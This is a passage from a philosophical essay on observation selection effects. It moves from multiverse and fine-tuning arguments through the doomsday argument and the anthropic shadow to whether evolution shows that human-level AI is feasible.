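White could reply that the angel would have heard about any inhabited universe, just as McGrath's Jane would have woken for any double six. Bostrom needs a reason to treat our own observations the same way.

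### Reasoning as a random observer

His reason is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called your reference class. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

These rules give different answers about the ova. Assume for now that your reference class contains only people who grew from the scientist's ova.

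- On White's view, your ovum had a 1 in 36 chance of success either way. The factor in favour of a hundred ova is 1, and their probability stays at 50 per cent.
- On self-sampling, what matters is whether there would be anybody to be. The chance of at least one child is 94 per cent with a hundred ova and 2.8 per cent with one. The factor is about 34, which raises the probability of a hundred ova to 97 per cent.
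- On self-indication, what matters is the expected number of children, which is a hundred times greater with a hundred ova. The factor is 100, and the probability rises to 99 per cent.

In a variant of this example, prisoners replace the ova. There is either one prisoner or a hundred, and each survives only if a guard rolls a double six for him. You are a prisoner and you survive. The prisoners who die were observers too, so they belong in your reference class. A prisoner picked at random has a 1 in 36 chance of being a survivor, whether there are a hundred prisoners or only one.

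| Factor favouring a hundred over one | White | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ova: the losers never exist | 1 | about 34 | 100 |
| Prisoners: the losers exist too | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Even the 100 in the bottom row comes from your being a prisoner, not from your surviving. On self-indication, you already had that much evidence for a hundred prisoners before the guard rolled the dice.

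The firing squad is therefore a poor model for the inference to many universes, and Leslie was wrong to suggest that the survivor could infer a huge number of other firing squads instead of a plot. The ova are a better model, because a universe without life contains no disappointed observers.

Self-sampling has its own difficulty because there is no agreed way to choose the reference class. If the class also includes billions of people conceived in the ordinary way, the factor for the ova rises from 34 to almost 100. A random person is then about a hundred times more likely to have come from the scientist's ova if she prepared a hundred of them than if she prepared one.

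### Do all reasonable rules favour a multiverse?

In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) try to answer White without deciding which rule is correct. In their toy model, there is either one universe or four. Each universe has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a single observer, whose room is equally likely to be any of four colours. You find yourself in a black room. They compare self-sampling and self-indication with compartmentalised conditionalisation, which uses only the probability that somebody has your evidence. They also work out the case in which every universe is certain to contain an observer.

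| Factor favouring four universes over one | Every universe has an observer | Each has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | about 2.7 | about 3.8 |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | 1 | about 3.4 |

All three rules favour four universes when life is improbable. But under self-indication, the support is just as strong when life is guaranteed, so it doesn't come from fine-tuning. White had made this point himself, and Isaacs and colleagues agree.

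Compartmentalised conditionalisation makes evidence for a multiverse far too easy to find. Suppose you give a multiverse of $10^{100}$ universes a prior probability of one in a million, and then read a 410-page book of random letters. It is extremely improbable that anyone would ever read that exact book, but almost $10^{100}$ times more probable if the multiverse exists. Under this rule, reading it should therefore make you practically certain that the multiverse exists. Of the three rules, only self-sampling makes the support depend entirely on fine-tuning, which is what Leslie needs. It also leads to the doomsday argument, a much-disputed case for thinking that humanity will end sooner than we expect.

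Since each rule has serious problems, Isaacs and colleagues also prove two theorems about rules in general. They assume that:

- the features of each universe are independent of the other universes and of how many there are;
- exact duplicates of a universe would give their inhabitants the same evidence;
- if two possible worlds have inhabited universes that match in this way, your evidence does not favour either world, however many empty universes they contain;
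- you are certain that there is at least one observer.

Their first theorem shows that if each universe has a probability $p$ of containing observers, your evidence favours $n$ universes over one, for any $n$ between 1 and $1/p$. The second covers any number of universes, but it also assumes that your evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe were inhabited. They admit that this assumption can fail. On self-sampling, for example, an unusually small population in your universe could favour there being only one universe.

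The case of two universes shows how the first theorem works. Suppose each universe has a probability $p=0.1$ of being inhabited. With two universes, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. The empty universe makes no difference to what anybody observes, so the evidence must favour two universes over one by at least $0.18/0.1=1.8$ to 1.

White would count only half of the 0.18, because in the other half this universe is empty and a different one is inhabited. Adding the remaining 0.09 to the 0.01 probability that both are inhabited gives 0.10, the same as for a single universe. But anybody living in the other universe would also call it "this universe" and would have the same evidence as you. Leaving out that possibility makes sense if you are a sleeper who already had a particular partner, but it is much harder to justify if you had no connection with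 either universe before you existed.

On this view, White's mistake is to move from the chance that a universe permits life to the probability that "this universe" does. Isaacs and colleagues imagine universes with numbers stamped on the outside, where the inhabitants can't see them. Universe One has a $1/n$ chance of permitting life. But somebody inside a universe doesn't know whether "this universe" refers to Universe One or Universe Two, so it doesn't follow that they should give "this universe permits life" a prior probability of $1/n$.

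The theorems depend on their assumptions, and real multiverse theories may violate the first one because, in theories of cosmic inflation for example, universes have a common origin. A God who insisted on at least one inhabited universe would also violate it, because a lone universe would then be certain to have life, while any given universe in a large collection would not. The theorems therefore support a multiverse over a single universe that arose by chance, but they don't help us choose between a multiverse and design.

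### Boyce's and Goff's defences of the objection

Boyce, in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, defends White by changing the background knowledge. He argues that when we argue from fine-tuning, we should start by assuming that this universe exists, then ask what we learn from the fact that it permits life. Any support that the mere existence of our universe gives to a multiverse would belong to a different argument.

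In Boyce's model, two coins determine whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice shows a double six. Before you take account of being in a room, the probability that both exist is 1 in 4. Boyce calculates the probability of a sentence such as "this room exists" by averaging over everyone who might be saying it. With equal weights, learning that this room exists raises the probability of two rooms to 1 in 2, and learning that you are awake in it doesn't change that. When he adapts self-sampling to the model, waking slightly lowers the probability, to 0.497. But if waking didn't depend on the dice, self-sampling would give only 1 in 3. So the dice matter under self-sampling, although Boyce describes their effect as only reducing the evidence against a second room.

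The ova example shows why Boyce's starting point matters. Suppose that a freezer holds a hundred ova, including yours, and that the scientist tosses a coin to decide whether to roll the dice for all of them or for one picked at random. If you assume that she rolled for yours, the double six is no evidence about how the coin landed. But she was a hundred times more likely to roll for yours if she used them all. Your total evidence therefore favours a hundred rolls by 100 to 1, though none of that support comes from the dice. Boyce has shown that one can consistently say fine-tuning adds no support for a multiverse, but not that our total evidence is neutral about one. White's own rule that we should use all our evidence counts against considering only the dice.

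Goff replies that the freezer contains a definite number of ova, while there is no such stock of possible universes. If infinitely many different universes could have existed, he argues, the probability that ours is among any finite number of actual ones is $1/\infty$, so its existence is no evidence for a multiverse. This is a reasonable objection to arguments that depend on the chance that this particular universe, or this particular person, would exist, but self-sampling requires only a probability that there would be any observers at all.

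Some philosophers reply to White that our universe could not have existed without permitting life, because a universe with different constants would have been a different universe. More universes would then make it more likely that ours exists. Goff's main argument is that this reply doesn't fit the best-known scientific theory of a multiverse, which combines eternal inflation with string theory. According to eternal inflation, space as a whole keeps expanding at an enormous rate forever, but particular regions stop expanding that fast, and each becomes a "bubble universe". String theory allows about $10^{500}$ ways for the extra dimensions of space to curl up, each giving different particles and forces. On the combined theory, random processes determine how the extra dimensions curl up in each region.

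Goff thinks that the region which became our universe would have been the same region if those processes had gone differently, much as you would have been the same person if you had grown up elsewhere. Our bubble therefore might not have permitted life, and the number of other bubbles had no effect on whether it permitted life. This is a good answer to philosophers who say that our universe had to have its actual constants, but Isaacs and colleagues don't rely on that claim. In their model, too, each universe might have been lifeless and has no influence on the others, yet all three rules favour four universes over one.

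## The same reasoning in Bostrom's work and in arguments about extinction and AI

Bostrom started partly from Leslie's work on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the first problem that his *Anthropic Bias* discusses at length, and the book then looks for a general theory of observation selection effects. Two of the thought experiments Bostrom uses to support self-sampling come from Leslie. In one, experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. Leslie thinks you should bet on the later one, because 5,000 of the 5,003 people would win that bet.

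In the other, the experimenters raise three people of one sex and, many centuries later, five thousand of the other sex. A woman who learns she belongs to one of these groups should conclude that the large group is almost certainly female. She might object that her genes are female, so she would have found herself female whichever group was large. Leslie rejects this objection, much as he rejects the survivor's remark that he couldn't have seen the marksmen hit him.

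In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom points out that Leslie never formulated self-sampling as a rule. Bostrom supplied the rule and used Leslie's stories to argue that people of different sexes and from different centuries can belong to one reference class. He also strengthened the argument from betting. If everyone in such an experiment is equally confident, they are protected from bets on which they are collectively certain to lose money only if their confidence matches the actual proportions.

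In both stories, however, you know there are 5,003 people in total. It is less clear how to reason when the total is unknown, and the doomsday argument depends on the answer.

### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised this argument but never published it. Leslie was the first to discuss it in print, and he defended it at length in *The end of the world* (1996), a survey of the ways humanity might die out.

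Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, gives some rough figures. About 10 per cent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity died out soon, your place in history would be fairly ordinary. But if humanity colonised the galaxy, you could easily be among the earliest 0.001 per cent of all humans. Suppose you initially gave early extinction a probability of 1 per cent and colonisation 99 per cent. If you treat yourself as a random pick from all humans, past and future, the odds on early extinction become:

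$$\frac{0.1}{0.00001}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 101$$

The probability you assign to early extinction has risen from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, although you have learned nothing about wars, diseases or any other danger.

Whitmire repeats a standard analogy in which an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered marbles or a million, and somebody draws number 7 at random. You should then be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the urn holds ten. Nobody disputes this, but the inference depends on the random draw, and it isn't obvious that anything similar happened to you.

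Leslie's own estimate was much lower than 99 per cent. According to Bostrom (2009), he put the probability that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, partly because of the doomsday argument. Leslie accepted that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, since there may then be no settled fact yet about how many people will ever live. He used the same population figures again in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010).

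Leslie's 1999 paper includes AI in a list of many dangers, along with nuclear and biological war, new diseases and nanotechnology. He says some people would welcome "computers replacing humans entirely". The doomsday argument does not single out any of these dangers. If you thought that AI accounted for a fifth of the risk of early extinction, and that all the dangers would end humanity after about the same total number of people had lived, you should still attribute a fifth of the risk to AI after accepting the argument.

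### Two replies

One reply is to adopt self-indication, which favours hypotheses with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the two rules using a simple example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On self-sampling, with all these people in your reference class, the probability of heads is 100/101. On self-indication, before learning your room number, you should think tails a hundred times more probable than heads because it would create a hundred times as many people. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

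The same thing happens with Leslie's figures. Colonising the galaxy would produce ten thousand times as many humans, so self-indication multiplies its odds by 10,000 before you consider when you live. Once you do, the probability of early extinction returns to 1 per cent.

This reply has serious drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, self-indication makes you certain that you live in one. The rule can also bring back pessimism in another way. We see no sign of other civilisations, so something must stop most planets from producing visible ones. Perhaps intelligent life rarely evolves, or perhaps it often evolves but then destroys itself or never leaves its home planet. Self-indication makes it more likely that the obstacle comes after beings like us evolve, since more of them would then exist.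 Such an obstacle could be self-destruction, though it need not be fatal.

The other reply concerns the reference class. In an example from Bostrom's thesis, God creates a man in room one whether a coin lands heads or tails, and adds a second occupant in room two only if it lands heads. You learn that you are in room one. If the second occupant would be a man like you, self-sampling lowers your probability of heads to one third. If it would be a stone, the probability stays at one half, because you could never have found yourself being a stone. The probability you assign to heads therefore depends on whether you include the possible occupant of room two in your reference class.

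Bostrom lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases for membership in our reference class, which matters for Leslie's worry about computers. Suppose they replace us and fill the galaxy. If they don't belong in the class, this future counts as an early end, and the doomsday argument makes it more probable. If they do belong, it is one of the heavily populated futures that the argument makes less probable. Nobody can use the argument to estimate the risk that AI will replace humanity without first deciding whether such computers belong in the class.

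Bostrom considers the doomsday argument inconclusive. His final theory leaves some freedom in the choice of reference class, and the argument requires a class that includes both present and future people. His verdict seems right. The emerald example shows that self-sampling is sensible when people know the total and share a situation, but it gives little support for applying it to populations that may never exist.

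Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, tries to repair the argument by reasoning from people's importance instead of their numbers. It seems very unlikely in advance that we would be among the most important people who will ever exist, yet our era looks like a crucial moment in history. Our apparent importance would be less surprising if humanity did not last much longer. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's main flaw, but that we still don't have to accept its conclusion.

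### The anthropic shadow

Another argument about extinction starts from past disasters rather than population. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that if we estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from how often they have happened, we will systematically underestimate the risk of the kinds that tend to leave no observers.

Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 in some period, and that when it happens, it leaves observers only one time in ten. The proportion of surviving histories that contain the catastrophe is:

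$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{1}{11}$$

The true probability is 5.5 times as high as the frequency survivors see. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no survivor would ever find one in the past, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates of such events deserve no confidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the lesson of the firing squad that survival is evidence. A civilisation that faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If the annual risk is 10 per cent, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Fifty years of survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 117 to 1, even though only survivors can do the calculation.

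Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this evidence cancels the supposed bias. Suppose the geological record covers eleven periods and contains one catastrophe, which life survived. You know that such catastrophes are fatal nine times in ten, and you want to know whether the probability of one occurring in a given period is 1/2 or 1/11.

- Surviving all eleven periods favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 281 to 1.
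- Given survival, a record with exactly one catastrophe favours 1/2 over 1/11 by about 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed.
- Together they favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

This is the same answer you would get if you tossed a coin eleven times, saw one head, and asked whether the probability of heads was 1/2 or 1/11. Thomas imagines that the coin's owner has a dog which sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog stays quiet throughout, the owner learns nothing more about the coin from its silence once he has counted the heads. Likewise, you learn nothing more from having survived once you have counted the catastrophes, and their observed frequency is a fair guide to their probability.

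Thomas also asks what a Martian should conclude from the same record. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she has no reason to correct for a selection effect. An Earthling with the same information differs from her only in knowing "I am the Earthling", which seems irrelevant to volcanoes.

In a 2005 paper, Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often some cosmic event might destroy our whole region of space. To avoid relying on our survival, they used the fact that Earth formed fairly late, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas also counts our survival as evidence, which raises the figure to 4.5 billion years.

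His conclusion does depend on a disputed choice between self-sampling and self-indication, as he acknowledges. Suppose there are so many planets like Earth that some would produce observers at either rate of catastrophe, and that observers appear only at the end of the eleven periods. On self-sampling, the factor of 281 disappears because only what a typical observer would see matters, and the record favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. On self-indication, the factor remains because the lower rate would leave 281 times as many observers. So anyone who accepts both self-sampling and a large enough universe should accept the anthropic shadow, at least for disasters that happened before there were any observers. It is much harder to defend for dangers within human history, because the people who died would have been observers too, like the prisoners whose guards failed to roll a double six.

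Ćirković and colleagues were writing about natural disasters. Applied to AI, their reasoning would imply that our survival so far tells us almost nothing about the risk, and that a record of near misses understates how often dangerous situations arise. On Thomas's view, by contrast, survival is evidence of safety and the record of near misses needs no correction.

In practice, the difference is small so far. Five years of survival favours a 1 per cent annual risk over a 10 per cent one by only about 1.6 to 1. AI systems also change from year to year, so surviving one generation of them is weak evidence about the next. Thomas remarks that we have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. The record of AI is uninformative mainly because it is short, which would be true even without an anthropic shadow.

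Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, applies similar reasoning to machines that copy themselves and spread through space. In his model, if such machines travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and set out from more than about one galaxy in a million, they would have filled half the universe by now. Kipping takes our existence as a sharp limit on how often anyone has launched them. But he also assumes that the filled regions contain no observers like us, so any such observer would be in an unfilled region. If the universe is large enough to contain some unfilled regions even when the machines are common, self-sampling gives us much less reason to think that they are rare.

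### Does evolution show that AI is feasible?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that evolution gives us reason to expect human-level AI. A blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

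Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, engineers would rerun evolution on computers. To simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year, they would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$. Shortcuts might reduce this requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but nobody knew which. The other version requires only that intelligence is not extremely hard to find, by whatever method. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

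An observation selection effect casts doubt on this assumption. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might require such luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$. Either way, every species that asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, an introduction taken from his book, Bostrom imagines asking all the aliens in the cosmos by telepathy whether intelligent life evolved on their planets. They would all answer yes, so we would learn nothing about how easily it happens.

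Self-indication overrides this worry. Easy evolution would produce about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us as hard evolution would, so self-indication strongly favours it before any other evidence is considered. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard. This reasoning settles a biological question with very little biological evidence, which few people will find reassuring.

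On self-sampling, our existence favours neither hypothesis, provided that intelligence would have evolved somewhere in either case. The hard hypothesis probably meets this condition only if the cosmos is vastly larger than the part we can see, which contains nowhere near $10^{1000}$ planets. Someone who accepts self-sampling and believes in Leslie's multiverse therefore has less reason to infer from our existence that AI is feasible than someone who believes in a single universe of modest size.

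Other evidence is not subject to this selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their ancestors, but they need not find impressive abilities in other branches of the tree of life. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. So it was probably not extremely hard for fairly clever animals to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. It might still have been hard to evolve neurons, or to get from a crow's abilities to ours.

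### Hard steps

Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the planet will remain habitable. He saw no reason why the two times should be similar, since the speed of evolution depends on biology and how long the Sun lasts depends on nuclear physics. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that we are a rare exception.

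Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", changes that would each normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explains their effect with locks. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about the people who succeed. In one successful run, the slowest three locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours looks no harder than one that normally takes one hour, so the dates of evolutionary events don't reveal how improbable they were.

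The dates do limit the number of such events. If there are $n$ hard steps, the proportion of successful planets that finish within a fraction $x$ of their habitable period is $x^n$. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, as estimated, we arrived roughly four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, about 21 per cent of successful planets would finish that early. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution did not need hundreds of extremely improbable events, and that at most one probably occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. This helps the case for AI, though a single hard step could still be arbitrarily improbable.

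The hard-steps model is now in dispute. Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps, and Kipping describes their challenge as forceful. On their account, complex life had to wait for the environment to change, for example for oxygen to build up in the air, and then evolved without extraordinary luck. If so, Carter was wrong to treat the pace of evolution as purely biological, and our late arrival is not a sign that intelligence is rare. Shulman and Bostrom had already allowed for such delays between hard steps, but Mills and colleagues argue that the delays could explain our late arrival without any hard steps.

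Whitmire's argument about the origin of life uses the same comparison of timescales. He gives equal starting odds to two possibilities, that life usually starts quickly and that it usually takes far longer than the time a planet has, and finds a probability above 91 per cent for the first. The selection effect among many planets still makes this result doubtful.

Present-day AI is more direct evidence of what engineers can do than the evolutionary record is. AI systems already prove new theorems, write large programs and carry out parts of scientific research, and their developers built them without rerunning evolution. Observation selection doesn't weaken this evidence, because we would still have been here to observe the result if the engineers had failed. The evolutionary record now bears on the narrower question of whether human brains have some ability that current methods cannot produce.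 Octopus intelligence, which evolved separately from ours, is a small reason to doubt that they do.
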